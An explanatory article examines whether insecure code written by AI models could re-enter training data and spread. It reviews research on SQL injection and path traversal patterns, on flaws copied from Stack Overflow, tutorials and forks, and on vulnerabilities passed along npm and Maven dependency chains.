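# Can insecure AI-written code spread through training data? Copying, dependencies and feedback loops

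## The proposed loop and the terms needed to examine it

Large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next, now write a good deal of new software. They learned to program largely from code that people had posted publicly, and some of what they write, including insecure code, ends up in the same places. Researchers have proposed that this could create a loop in which one model writes a security flaw, somebody publishes the code, and a later model trains on it and writes the flaw again. Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop for security. Researchers do have evidence on separate parts of it, and a longer record of flaws spreading in two older ways, through copied code and shared software packages.

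### One flaw, followed round the loop

Websites usually keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor searches for an item, the site builds a command containing what the visitor typed. The quick way to do this is to paste the typed text into the command, between quotation marks.

MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in the non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example in which a command should fetch only the items that belong to the logged-in user, wiley, and have the name wiley typed. If wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after "name" closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition always holds, and the database returns every item in the table, whoever owns it. On some databases, a slightly different input adds a second command that deletes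 the items. This kind of attack is called SQL injection. The usual repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as an instruction. The two versions behave the same for most honest visitors, although the apostrophe in a surname such as O'Reilly breaks the version that pastes text into the command. A developer who only tries out the search box may therefore not notice the weakness.

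Suppose a developer asks a model for an item search and gets the pasted version. The search works, and the developer publishes the project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. Some months later, an AI company gathers public repositories as training material, including this one, and its next model learns from the pasted query as one more example of how to search a table. Another developer asks that model for an item search and gets code with the same flaw. Each step is plausible, but the story is an illustration, not a documented case.

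A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. Two catalogues, CWE and CVE, are used to identify these flaws. A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, such as SQL injection, which is CWE-89. A CVE record describes one specific vulnerability in one specific product. For example, CVE-2026-60137 is an SQL injection flaw in WordPress Core, the software behind many websites. According to the security training organisation SANS, it was added to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 21 July 2026. One type of weakness can have many instances. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 28,436 records that refer to CWE-89.

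Instances of the same weakness can look different. In CVE-2026-46359, a flaw that appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, the question-and-answer software phpMyFAQ uses a formatting function to insert login tokens into a database command. MITRE's example makes the same mistake by joining pieces of text with plus signs. "Insecure pattern" is therefore the best term for what could spread through training data. It means a recurring way of writing some piece of code that leaves it open to attack, whatever the exact wording.

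To find such patterns in bulk, researchers mostly use static analysers, programs that examine code without running it and flag whatever matches their rules. They miss flaws that their rules do not describe. They can also flag harmless code, so a flagged line is weaker evidence of a flaw than a working attack.

A code corpus is a large collection of program text. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two that developers have used. The first version of The Stack holds 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. The Pile, a mostly natural-language collection of 825 gigabytes, includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub and 32 gigabytes from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its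 output, until the model predicts the text in such a corpus well. Post-training consists of the smaller rounds of training that follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or rewarding good answers. Insecure code can enter at either stage. Post-training can also make a model less likely to reproduce a pattern it learned in pretraining, which is one reason the corpus alone does not determine what the model will write.

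### CSET's statement of the worry, and its evidence

The CSET report, published in November 2024, contains an early and clear statement of the loop. Ji and colleagues warned that insecure output from AI tools could enter open-source repositories and be used to train later models, making those models less secure. They were also concerned that if AI tools make different mistakes from human programmers, the mix of flaws in public code will shift as the AI-written share rises, and future models will learn from that new mix. They acknowledged that nobody knew how the code being generated then would affect future models, and that secrecy about training data would make the loop hard to trace. CSET's summary places the loop in the last of three categories of risk, after insecure output and attacks on the models themselves.

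Most of Ji and colleagues' evidence concerned the first step. They gave five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open ones) the same 67 requests for C programs, then ran the results through ESBMC, a checker that searches for ways a program could break a safety rule, such as reading memory it should not touch. About 48% of the programs compiled and contained a bug that ESBMC detected. About 30% passed. The rest did not compile or left the checker without a verdict. The requests came from a set that other researchers had built to provoke insecure code, and Ji and colleagues describe their figure as a rough upper bound. The models date from early 2024, and the common bugs were memory errors, to which C is especially prone, so the 48% figure is useless for estimating how often a current model pastes user input into a database query.

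Ji and colleagues relied on other research for the later steps. Yujia Fu and colleagues had examined 452 snippets that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written in public projects. They found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones, so flawed AI-written code was at least getting published. For the step in which a new model trains on such code, Ji and colleagues cited two papers on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Neither paper tested whether code became less secure. The loop was a reasonable inference from related results, and CSET presented it as a possibility.

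More recent statements describe a similar loop. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes AI-written code entering GitHub and then the next training corpus, where the next model learns from it, but adds the condition that developers collect the code without review.

### Four links

The proposal combines four claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others. Models write the insecure pattern (emission). The code passes review and stays published (survival). It gets into a later model's training data (re-entry). The later model repeats the pattern because of those examples (learning).

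Emission is the easiest to measure. A researcher sets a task that has both a secure and an insecure solution, collects many answers and calculates the share that are insecure, which is the emission rate. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, uses this method in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Its test consists of 80 functions to complete, in four programming languages and with four types of weakness, including SQL injection. The instructions do not require the insecure solution, and a static analyser checks which one the model chose.

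Survival depends on people and the tools they use to check code. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, looked at 675 security-related pull requests that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. A pull request is a proposed change, which the project's maintainers merge or refuse. The researchers ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one new alert, and 17 of the 853 alerts concerned SQL injection. The breakdown by agent implies that maintainers merged 51 of the 104 flagged changes and refused 29, with 24 still open. Of the changes they had decided on, maintainers merged 64% of those flagged and 61% of the rest.

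In this sample, flagged code was merged about as often as unflagged code. The relevant measure is the survival ratio, which compares how likely insecure code is to pass review and stay published with how likely secure code for the same task is to do so. The figures suggest a ratio near one at the merging stage, but they don't establish it, because the changes addressed different tasks, nobody confirmed that each alert marked an exploitable flaw, and merged code can still be fixed later.

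Some insecure AI-written code does end up in public projects. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, lists 78 vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 that it links to AI coding tools. For each one, SSLab starts from the change that fixed the flaw, traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and checks that change for a signature left by an AI tool. The tracker therefore misses flaws introduced by tools that leave no signature. It also includes only flaws that were found and publicly fixed, while the loop depends on flaws that nobody has found.

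Re-entry into training data is much harder to observe from outside. An AI company chooses which repositories to collect, may remove duplicates or low-quality files, and rarely publishes the resulting dataset. A flawed file can stay on GitHub for years without being used to train a model.

Even if insecure AI-written code does reach a training set, the model won't necessarily learn from it. A handful of pasted queries among many thousands of parameterised ones might have no detectable effect. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the AI-written insecure examples, and compare the emission rates.

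The loop exists only if all four links hold, but even then a flaw need not become more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the public examples of some database task use an insecure pattern, and that a model trained on them uses it in only 10% of its answers. If people publish those answers without review until they make up half of the examples in the next corpus, the pattern's share falls to 25%. Every link held and the later model learned from AI-written flaws, but the pattern became rarer because the AI-written code used it less often than the existing code did. Whether a flaw becomes more common depends on the loop gain, which is the product of the AI-written share of new code, the survival ratio, and how strongly a model amplifies or dampens the patterns in its training data.

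### Two processes that look like the loop

A model can write SQL injection flaws without ever having seen AI-written code, because human programmers had already written plenty of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a model trained on public human code reproduces the insecurity of that code. This is inheritance, in which flaws pass once, from people to the model, and the model's output doesn't have to re-enter training data.

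*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examines an old human-written pattern that allows path traversal, which lets a visitor read files outside the folder the program should expose. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for this kind of program without mentioning security, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable. When they asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 still were. The results fit the view that the chatbots had learned a widespread human mistake, and give no reason to suspect that they had learned it from earlier chatbots' output. Much of the literature on training data has the same limit. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, found ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with insecure output. Those papers provide evidence about learning, but they don't settle the questions of survival and re-entry, since a model presumably learns from a flawed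 example in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. To distinguish the loop from inheritance, researchers would have to trace a later model's flaw to an earlier model's output, or show that removing AI-written code from the corpus lowers the emission rate.

The other process that resembles the loop is repeated editing within a session. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with 10 secure programs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, "improve" each one for 10 rounds under each of 4 prompting strategies, producing 400 versions with no human correction between rounds. They report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, and in one case study the model replaced a safe database query with one built by pasting strings together. The direction of the result deserves more trust than its size, because the starting programs were secure and the abstract does not give the baseline count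 for the 37.6% increase.

GPT-4o's weights stayed the same throughout this experiment. Each round put the previous version of the program into the model's context, the text it works from while answering. If the researchers had deleted all 400 versions, nothing from the experiment would have remained in the model. Output became input and security fell, as in the proposed loop, but the experiment did not involve publishing the code, collecting it in a corpus or training a later model. The result is relevant to emission because heavily reworked code may contain more flaws than a first draft, so there may be more flaws to publish.

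Repeated rounds of revision by a model can make code more secure or less secure. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 chains of edits by GPT-4o and reports a degradation rate of 28.6% even when prompts explicitly asked for stronger security. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five code models reviewed and corrected their own answers three times, and the average share of secure answers rose from 70.74% to 79.43%. The studies used different tasks and models, and it is hard to say which difference matters most.

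Context can also carry a flaw from one file to another. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, models that can explore a repository and edit its files, on 20 functions to complete in real C and C++ projects. For each function, the researchers prepared two versions of the project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of answers that compiled and withstood a known attack was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not limited to weaker systems. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result, because the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code.

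Again, no model was retrained, and each trial ended after a single contribution. But here the flaw can outlast the session if a developer keeps the new function. The project then contains one more insecure example for the next agent to follow, and the pattern can spread through that project within days. Programmers were already spreading flaws by copying nearby code long before coding agents existed.

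## How copied code spreads a flaw

Programmers routinely copy code from other projects, from question-and-answer sites and from tutorials. If the code has a flaw, the copy usually has it too. Researchers have studied this mainly in code that people wrote and copied. Their results show how long a published flaw can survive and how many flawed examples were already public when companies began training models on code, but not how AI-written flaws spread.

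### What counts as a copy, and why it misses the fix

Code clones are pieces of code that match each other, and researchers usually sort them into four types. A Type 1 clone is identical to the original apart from spacing and comments. A Type 2 clone also has different names or fixed values, such as the name of a variable or a database table. A Type 3 clone has whole lines added, removed or altered. A Type 4 clone does the same job with code written differently.

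The item search that pastes a visitor's text into a database command keeps its SQL injection flaw when its variables are renamed (Type 2), because renaming doesn't change how the program behaves. Adding a line that records each search (Type 3) also leaves the flaw in place, although a different edit might happen to remove it. Matching behaviour (Type 4) is poor evidence that code is insecure, because a search that uses a parameterised query does the same job for ordinary visitors without the flaw. It is also poor evidence of copying, because two programmers who have never seen each other's work can both write the flawed version.

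When developers fix a flaw in the original project, the fix doesn't change copies of the code in other repositories. A copy that still has the flaw is called a vulnerable clone, and there is no record of where it came from unless somebody left a note. The usual warning tools don't help much. Dependabot, GitHub's service for flagging known vulnerabilities, checks the packages that a project declares it uses, and that list doesn't include pasted code.

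Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, describe one snippet, posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in January 2013, that contained three weaknesses. Nobody had revised it by December 2018, but by July 2020 an edit had removed two of the three. Anyone who copied the snippet before that edit still has all three weaknesses, unless they have since updated their copy.

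### A flawed file server

*Eradicating the Unseen*, by Akhoundali and colleagues, gives the fullest account of a copied flaw. It traces a short path traversal pattern from its early appearances online into public projects. The code is a small file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A visitor requests a file by putting its path in the web address. The program joins that path to the location of its public folder, simplifies the result and sends back whatever file is there. But a path can include steps that mean "go up one folder", and the program never checks that the final location is still inside the public folder. With enough upward steps, a visitor can read other files on the server, including system files and private settings.

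The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010. It was on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing short pieces of code, where it collected 543 stars (bookmarks from other users). In 2015 the pattern appeared in a document written by Mozilla's developer community, and nobody fixed it there until 2022. It also appeared in a Stack Overflow answer in late 2015 and in another question on the site in 2016. One of those pages had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses taught the pattern too.

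A developer commented on the Gist in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and found it safe. The same exchange happened again in 2018. On Stack Overflow, a developer suspected the flaw but could not demonstrate it, and readers kept assuming the code was safe.

Akhoundali and colleagues think the main reason was the way people tested it. Web browsers remove the upward steps from an address before sending the request, and so does curl, a command-line tool for fetching web pages, unless the user turns that behaviour off. A developer who tried an attack this way would see it fail because the server had received a harmless request. The people who dismissed the warnings relied on this kind of test, which could not have revealed the flaw. Attackers can use software that sends the address unchanged.

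To find out how far the pattern had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for files with the relevant function names and ran the static analyser Semgrep on the results. They then started the flagged programs in isolation and attacked them. For each attack, they put a file with random contents outside the public folder and tried to fetch it. If the server returned those contents, this confirmed the flaw.

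The search produced 41,870 files from 40,546 projects, and Semgrep flagged 8,397 of the files. Of these, 3,908 would not run automatically. The attack worked on 1,756 of the remaining 4,489. That is a minimum, because some of the programs that failed to start were also vulnerable. The researchers ran the 30 most popular of these by hand, and 9 had the flaw. The number of vulnerable projects grew quickly until 2017, soon after the pattern had appeared on the more popular sites. The timing is consistent with copying, but it doesn't show where any one project got its code, and GitHub was also growing over the same years.

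The researchers produced the repairs fairly easily with GPT-4. The typical patch added five lines, and 1,600 patches passed automatic checks. Getting projects to use them was harder. Of the 464 projects that received full details of the flaw, 63 (14%) fixed it. These included 13 of the 31 very popular projects, which the researchers contacted privately, and 50 of the 433 projects that received a public pull request. Some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing, and two took the report for spam. The researchers decided not to tell most owners of unpopular or abandoned projects about the flaw, partly because a flood of public warnings would also have shown attackers where to look.

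Akhoundali and colleagues used this same pattern in the chatbot test mentioned earlier. They made each request ten times with each chatbot and attacked the resulting servers. When a request didn't mention security, they followed up in the same conversation by asking the chatbot to make its code secure. This reduced the number of vulnerable answers from 76 of 80 to 42, compared with 56 when they asked for a secure server from the start. Nearly half of the revised versions withstood the attack, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain every failure.

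The chatbots in this test are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The test included GPT-3.5 and the "balanced" mode of Microsoft's Copilot, neither of which wrote a single secure server. The test also doesn't show where the chatbots learned the pattern. The researchers say it is unclear whether GitHub projects or teaching materials had the greater influence. Joining two paths may also just be the obvious way to write a file server, in which case a model might produce the flaw without having seen many copies of this snippet. The result is good evidence that at least those chatbots produce the flaw, but weaker evidence that they learned it from copied code.

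### From answers and tutorials into projects

Programmers who copy from Stack Overflow sometimes link to the answer in their code, which lets researchers trace the snippet. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), Verdi, Sami and colleagues started with 1,325 answers that contained C++ code and were linked from files on GitHub. Counting every edited version, the answers held 72,483 snippets. After grouping exact duplicates, the researchers had 2,056 distinct snippets to read by hand.

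Reviewers judged 99 snippets vulnerable, from 69 answers, or about 5% of the total. The judgements were difficult. Before discussing the snippets, the three main reviewers scored only 0.26 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a group of 12 graduate students settled the cases by majority vote. The category was also broad, and its most common label was "bad coding practices". One of the 69 answers, with more than 174,000 views, contains code that generates a random string. The code can write one character beyond the memory set aside for it, and its output is not very random. That may be harmless in a game but serious in a program that creates passwords.

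Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers, but a file can link to an answer without containing the flawed lines. When they searched the linked files for distinctive parts of each snippet, they found 287 that appeared to contain the flawed code. Manual review showed that developers had corrected the problem in 34 of these files and that 253 still had it. The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing the 2,859 links as GitHub projects that reused the vulnerable snippets.

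The true number of copies is probably much higher than 253, because the method only finds copies that link back to Stack Overflow. In an earlier survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, about half the respondents had copied code from Stack Overflow without crediting it. Verdi and colleagues' own data end in 2018. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six other security studies of Stack Overflow with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. In one, the proportion of C and C++ snippets with weaknesses had risen and the mix of weaknesses had changed. They did not repeat the study by Verdi and colleagues, but its 5% may well be out of date too.

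Developers who copy code from a tutorial rarely link to it in their own code, so researchers have to recognise the copied code itself. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues entered six phrases, such as "php search form", into Google and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six had SQL injection flaws, and three allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser.

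The researchers then turned the flawed code into templates. They replaced variable names and pieces of text with blanks, but kept the order of operations and which variable fed into which step. A template therefore matches a Type 2 clone, where someone has changed the names, but misses a Type 3 clone with an extra line in the middle.

The researchers searched 64,415 projects written in PHP, a language common on websites, and found 820 matches. They read these by hand and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities, about 80% of them SQL injection. Eight of the vulnerabilities were replicas of code from a single SQL tutorial on Google's first page of results.

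The eight replicas are strong evidence of copying. The other 109 vulnerabilities have the same structure as tutorial code, but that structure is simple and programmers could have arrived at it in other ways. One template made from an SQL injection flaw matched a path traversal flaw because both programs passed a visitor's input straight to a sensitive function. Unruh and colleagues describe the link between tutorials and vulnerabilities as substantial but not necessarily causal.

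All eight replicas were in little-known projects. The researchers found about one vulnerability for every 3,000 projects in the most popular group, those with at least ten stars, compared with one for every 500 in the rest. They attribute this difference to better-known projects having mostly moved to newer database functions that avoid the classic form of SQL injection. If they are right, better standard tools removed the flaw from many projects without anyone having to trace it to a tutorial.

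### Flaws that outlive the fix

People also copy whole files and libraries. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) calls a flaw an "orphan vulnerability" when it remains in copied code after it has been fixed in another project. The paper's method continues work from a 2021 hackathon, described in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (Reid, Eng and colleagues, 2021).

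It relies on World of Code, an archive of nearly all public open-source software. The archive identifies each version of a file by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so identical files have identical fingerprints. The researchers collected the fingerprints of a file's versions from before a fix, then looked for projects whose current file matched one of them. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the method misses edited copies.

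The researchers studied four flaws, including two in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and one in libpng, which reads and writes PNG images. The older OpenSSL flaw is Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory and became famous in 2014.

| Flaw | Date of the original fix | Projects with a vulnerable version | Projects with a known fixed version | Projects with some other version |
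|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (OpenSSL) | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| CVE-2017-12652 (libpng) | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| CVE-2021-3449 (OpenSSL) | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

"Some other version" means that somebody had changed the file and the researchers could not tell from the fingerprints whether the flaw was gone. They read ten such files from the libpng search and found that eight no longer had the flaw.

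Much of the software in the table is inactive or duplicated. Grouping related repositories reduced the 1,614 projects with the 2021 OpenSSL flaw to 132, and only 23 of those had changed in the previous six months. Of the 121 projects with Heartbleed, 113 had shown no activity since before the 2014 fix. But four of the 132 OpenSSL projects had more than 10,000 stars, so the flaw affected popular projects too. Inactive projects can also spread flaws, because anyone can copy from them and an AI company can collect them as training data.

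In *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) applied a similar method to 3,615 known flaws that were each fixed by changing one file. They found that other projects had copied 3,014 of the flawed files, with 3.04 million copies in about 719,000 projects. Of these copies, 94.4% stayed identical to a flawed version throughout the project's history. Developers had replaced 3.3% with a fixed version and changed the other 2.3% in ways the researchers could not classify.

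The 94.4% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of neglect. The list of flaws runs to November 2022, but the archive's contents date from late 2021, so the newest flaws may not have had a fix to copy yet. The method also treats every version before a fix as flawed, including any older than the flaw. And a project can contain a flawed file without using it in a way an attacker could exploit. Even so, only very large corrections would turn 3.3% into a high rate of repair.

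In 95.4% of cases, the copied file had the same folder path as the original, which suggests that people had usually copied an entire library. These copies may influence AI models less than one would expect from their number, because a company that removes duplicate files before training reduces thousands of identical copies to one example. Copies of the Node.js file server would be harder to remove this way, because their variable names and style differ from project to project.

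A fork is a copy of a repository that keeps the original's history. Unlike a pasted snippet, it has a recorded link to its source, but its maintainers still have to bring in any fixes made there. PANDA, a tool for analysing programs, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and has been developed separately for more than a decade. QEMU's developers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA's maintainers did not bring in the fix. Vulnerability databases usually cover only the repository named in the CVE record, so they listed QEMU's flawed versions but missed PANDA's later flawed versions.

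In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) used shared commit history to trace known flaws from 7,162 repositories to 2.2 million forks that might be affected. They then checked 195 cases involving popular forks and severe flaws. They confirmed 135 of these (69%) by reading the code, and maintainers confirmed nine. If a similar proportion holds more widely, a very large number of forks are affected, but many forks are temporary copies made to propose one change.

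### What decides how far a copied flaw spreads

Code that more people see has more chances to be copied. The C++ answers that Verdi and colleagues studied had more than 95,000 views on average, and the vulnerable tutorials were among the first results on Google. But *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a study of copying across open-source software, found that small projects are also sources of copied code. It counted only exact copies, so it probably underestimates how much code is copied.

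Publicity probably helps to get copied flaws fixed. Among projects with either a vulnerable or a known fixed version, 96% had the fix for Heartbleed and fewer than 1% had the fix for the libpng flaw. Heartbleed was international news, which is a likely reason for the difference but not the only possible one. Developers had had seven years to deal with Heartbleed and about three and a half to deal with the libpng flaw. Heartbleed had also been in released versions of OpenSSL for only two years, while the researchers treated 951 old versions of the libpng file as potentially vulnerable. Without such publicity, a few correct comments under the popular file server snippet did not stop people from using it.

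Ease of reuse matters as well. The file server is a few lines long, needs no extra packages and works as soon as somebody pastes it in. For larger pieces of code, copying also depends on what alternatives developers have. C accounted for 63.7% of the copied files found by Reid, Rahkema and Walden. They point out that C is older than package managers, the tools that install and update other people's code, and that most C and C++ developers still don't use them. That can't fully explain the copying, because C++ files made up about 10% of the original flawed files but only 1.3% of the copies. Package managers don't always prevent copying either. About two-thirds of the copied JavaScript files were installed through one and then saved by developers in their own repositories.

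Copied flaws stay in circulation when developers are slow to fix them, and telling developers about a flaw often isn't enough to get it fixed. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus offered a patch for the libpng flaw to 82 active projects and waited up to two weeks. Seven accepted it, one updated libpng instead, two chose to keep the vulnerable code and the rest did not answer. Verdi and colleagues reported flaws in 174 places and received 15 replies. Two developers said they had fixed the problem, and eight had decided to leave the code alone because they did not expect it to be exposed online. That may be reasonable for their own projects, but others can still copy the flawed code.

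Reid, Rahkema and Walden had better results when they wrote to popular projects that published a contact address for security reports. Two-thirds replied, and half had fixed the flaw within a month. These projects had already shown that they took security seriously, so others may not respond as well. Only 1.7% of all the projects with copied flaws had a security policy of this kind.

Half of the copied flaws that developers eventually fixed were gone within 80 days, but in projects with at least 100 stars, half lasted more than three years. This is probably because most of the other projects were too short-lived to record a slow repair, rather than because popular projects are so much slower to fix flaws. The typical project in the data was active for one month and had one author. If a project ends before anybody fixes the flaw, that flaw isn't counted in the repair times, and the flawed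 file stays online.

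## How dependencies spread a flaw

A project can use other people's code without keeping a copy in its own repository. Its developers list the packages they need, and a package manager downloads them. If a package has a flaw, every program that installs it gets the flaw. But the list shows where the code came from, and the package's maintainers can publish a repaired version for everyone. AI coding tools now often choose the packages and their versions.

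### How one release reaches thousands of programs

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Developers publish packages in public online registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A project lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest. Those packages have their own manifests, so the package manager follows the lists until it has every package required. A transitive dependency is a package that a program uses only because another package needs it.

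Suppose a developer builds an online shop with a web framework. The framework uses a package that handles uploaded files, and that package uses another one to unpack compressed files. If the unpacking package has a flaw, the shop has it too, even though its developer never chose that package and may not know it exists.

When the maintainers release a repaired version, 1.4.3, the package manager can install it without anyone changing a manifest if the upload package accepts a range of versions, such as any release from 1.4 up to but not including 2.0. If the upload package requires exactly 1.4.2, its own maintainers have to publish an update first, and the framework's maintainers may have to do the same. Many projects also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones, so that everyone working on the project gets the same code. The flawed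 version stays in place until somebody updates the lock file. Version ranges can also let in a bad new release as easily as a fix.

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped 676,539 npm packages and the 4.5 million direct dependencies between them, using data up to April 2018. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but on about 80 when indirect dependencies were included. Between 134,774 and 166,086 packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most influential packages. For most of the period, 30% to 40% of packages depended, directly or indirectly, on a package with an unfixed flaw. That share includes flaws that became public only later, and the researchers linked packages by name without checking versions.

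*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, did check versions. It took a random sample of 1,077,946 packages from a 2023 list and looked up which release of each dependency they would receive. It found at least one known vulnerability among the dependencies of 21.6% of the packages. Many packages have no dependencies, and among those that do, the share was about 35%. Just seven flaws made up a quarter of all cases. The studies' methods are too different to tell whether npm became safer after 2018.

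According to *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), only a small fraction of releases on Maven Central contain a known flaw themselves, but nearly half have one among their transitive dependencies.

The best-known case is Log4j, a Java package that programs use to keep a record of what they do. It had a flaw, made public in December 2021, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central with at least one version that depended on the affected code, more than 8% of the registry. Google later reduced the count to just over 17,000, or about 4%, because only one of the two Log4j components it had first included had the flaw. Even 4% is high, since the median flaw on Maven Central affects less than 0.1% of packages.

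In Google's first count, only about 7,000 of the affected packages used Log4j directly. The rest got it through other packages, sometimes through a chain nine steps long. Within a week, about 13% of the affected packages had a repaired release. Google considered this a fast response but expected the remainder to take years. Java developers commonly ask for a specific version of a package, while npm developers more often accept a range. In a Java chain, maintainers at several points may therefore have to update their packages before a fix reaches the end of it.

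### How long a fix takes to arrive

Robinson and colleagues found a median of 4 years and 11 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the fix, presumably because most of the flaws went unnoticed for much of that time. For 83% of the flaws in their data, a fix was ready by the time the flaw became public. Delays after that therefore come mostly from the projects that use the package.

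Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019), in *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, followed the fixes for 617 flaws through 416,582 downstream packages. When the fix was in a package's newest line of releases, the packages that depended on it directly took a median of 164 days to adopt it. Packages one step further down the chain took another 157 days, and those a step below them took another 130. Medians can't simply be added, but a fix that has to pass through three packages could easily take more than a year.

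Maintainers rarely publish a security fix by itself. In a sample of 231 npm releases that fixed a flaw, the median fix was 10 lines long, and in 92% of the releases, at most one in seven changes was related to the fix. Developers who want the fix have to accept the other changes too, some of which may break their program.

Projects that have fallen behind on updates need a larger one to get a fix. When maintainers published a fix as a small "patch" release, only 21% of the direct users in the study could adopt it with a similarly small update. Another 59% needed a larger update, and 20% stopped using the package.

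*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 832 flaws on Maven Central and 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a flawed version. The median flaw reached nine projects, while the top 10% of flaws accounted for 72% of the cases. In 85% of the 1,677 cases with known adoption dates, the project adopted the fix after the flaw had appeared in the US government's vulnerability database, and the median delay among these late adopters was 88 days. Both figures cover only projects that eventually updated. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) reports that direct users took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix.

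Hasan and colleagues also read 171 of the pull requests and discussions behind the updates, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance rather than in response to the warning. Automation may therefore help more than better warnings. Dependabot can also propose an update whenever a package has a new release. Where developers had set this up, the median time from release to adoption was 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days where there was no sign of Dependabot. Projects that set it up may be better maintained in other ways, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Only 8.5% of the adoptions came from projects that had set up these automatic proposals.

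### Having a flawed package and being exposed to it

A package may contain hundreds of functions, and a program that installs it may use only three. If the flaw is in a function that the program never runs, an attacker usually can't exploit it through that program. Counting every program that depends on a flawed package therefore overstates how many are at risk.

To get a better estimate, researchers build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They follow the calls from the program's own functions through its dependencies to see whether any path leads to the flawed function. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) applied this method to about 3 million package releases on Maven Central. Around 40% of the releases had a known flaw in their dependencies, but fewer than 1% had a call path to the flawed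 code.

The two ways of counting can also rank flaws differently. A flaw in netty-codec-http, which handles web traffic, was in the dependencies of 142,177 releases, but only 90 could reach it. A flaw in dom4j, which reads XML files, was in the dependencies of 47,820 releases, and 1,438 could reach it. A maintainer who ranked the two flaws by the number of dependent releases would fix the one in netty-codec-http first, even though far more releases could reach the one in dom4j.

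The "fewer than 1%" figure is approximate. Mir and colleagues treated almost any function in a package as a possible starting point, which tends to make the count too high. They also needed a record of each fix to identify the flawed function, and some records are missing, which makes the count too low. But the missing records can't explain most of the gap. For the ten most widespread flaws, all of which they could trace to specific functions, 786,921 releases had the flaw among their dependencies and 4,485 could reach it.

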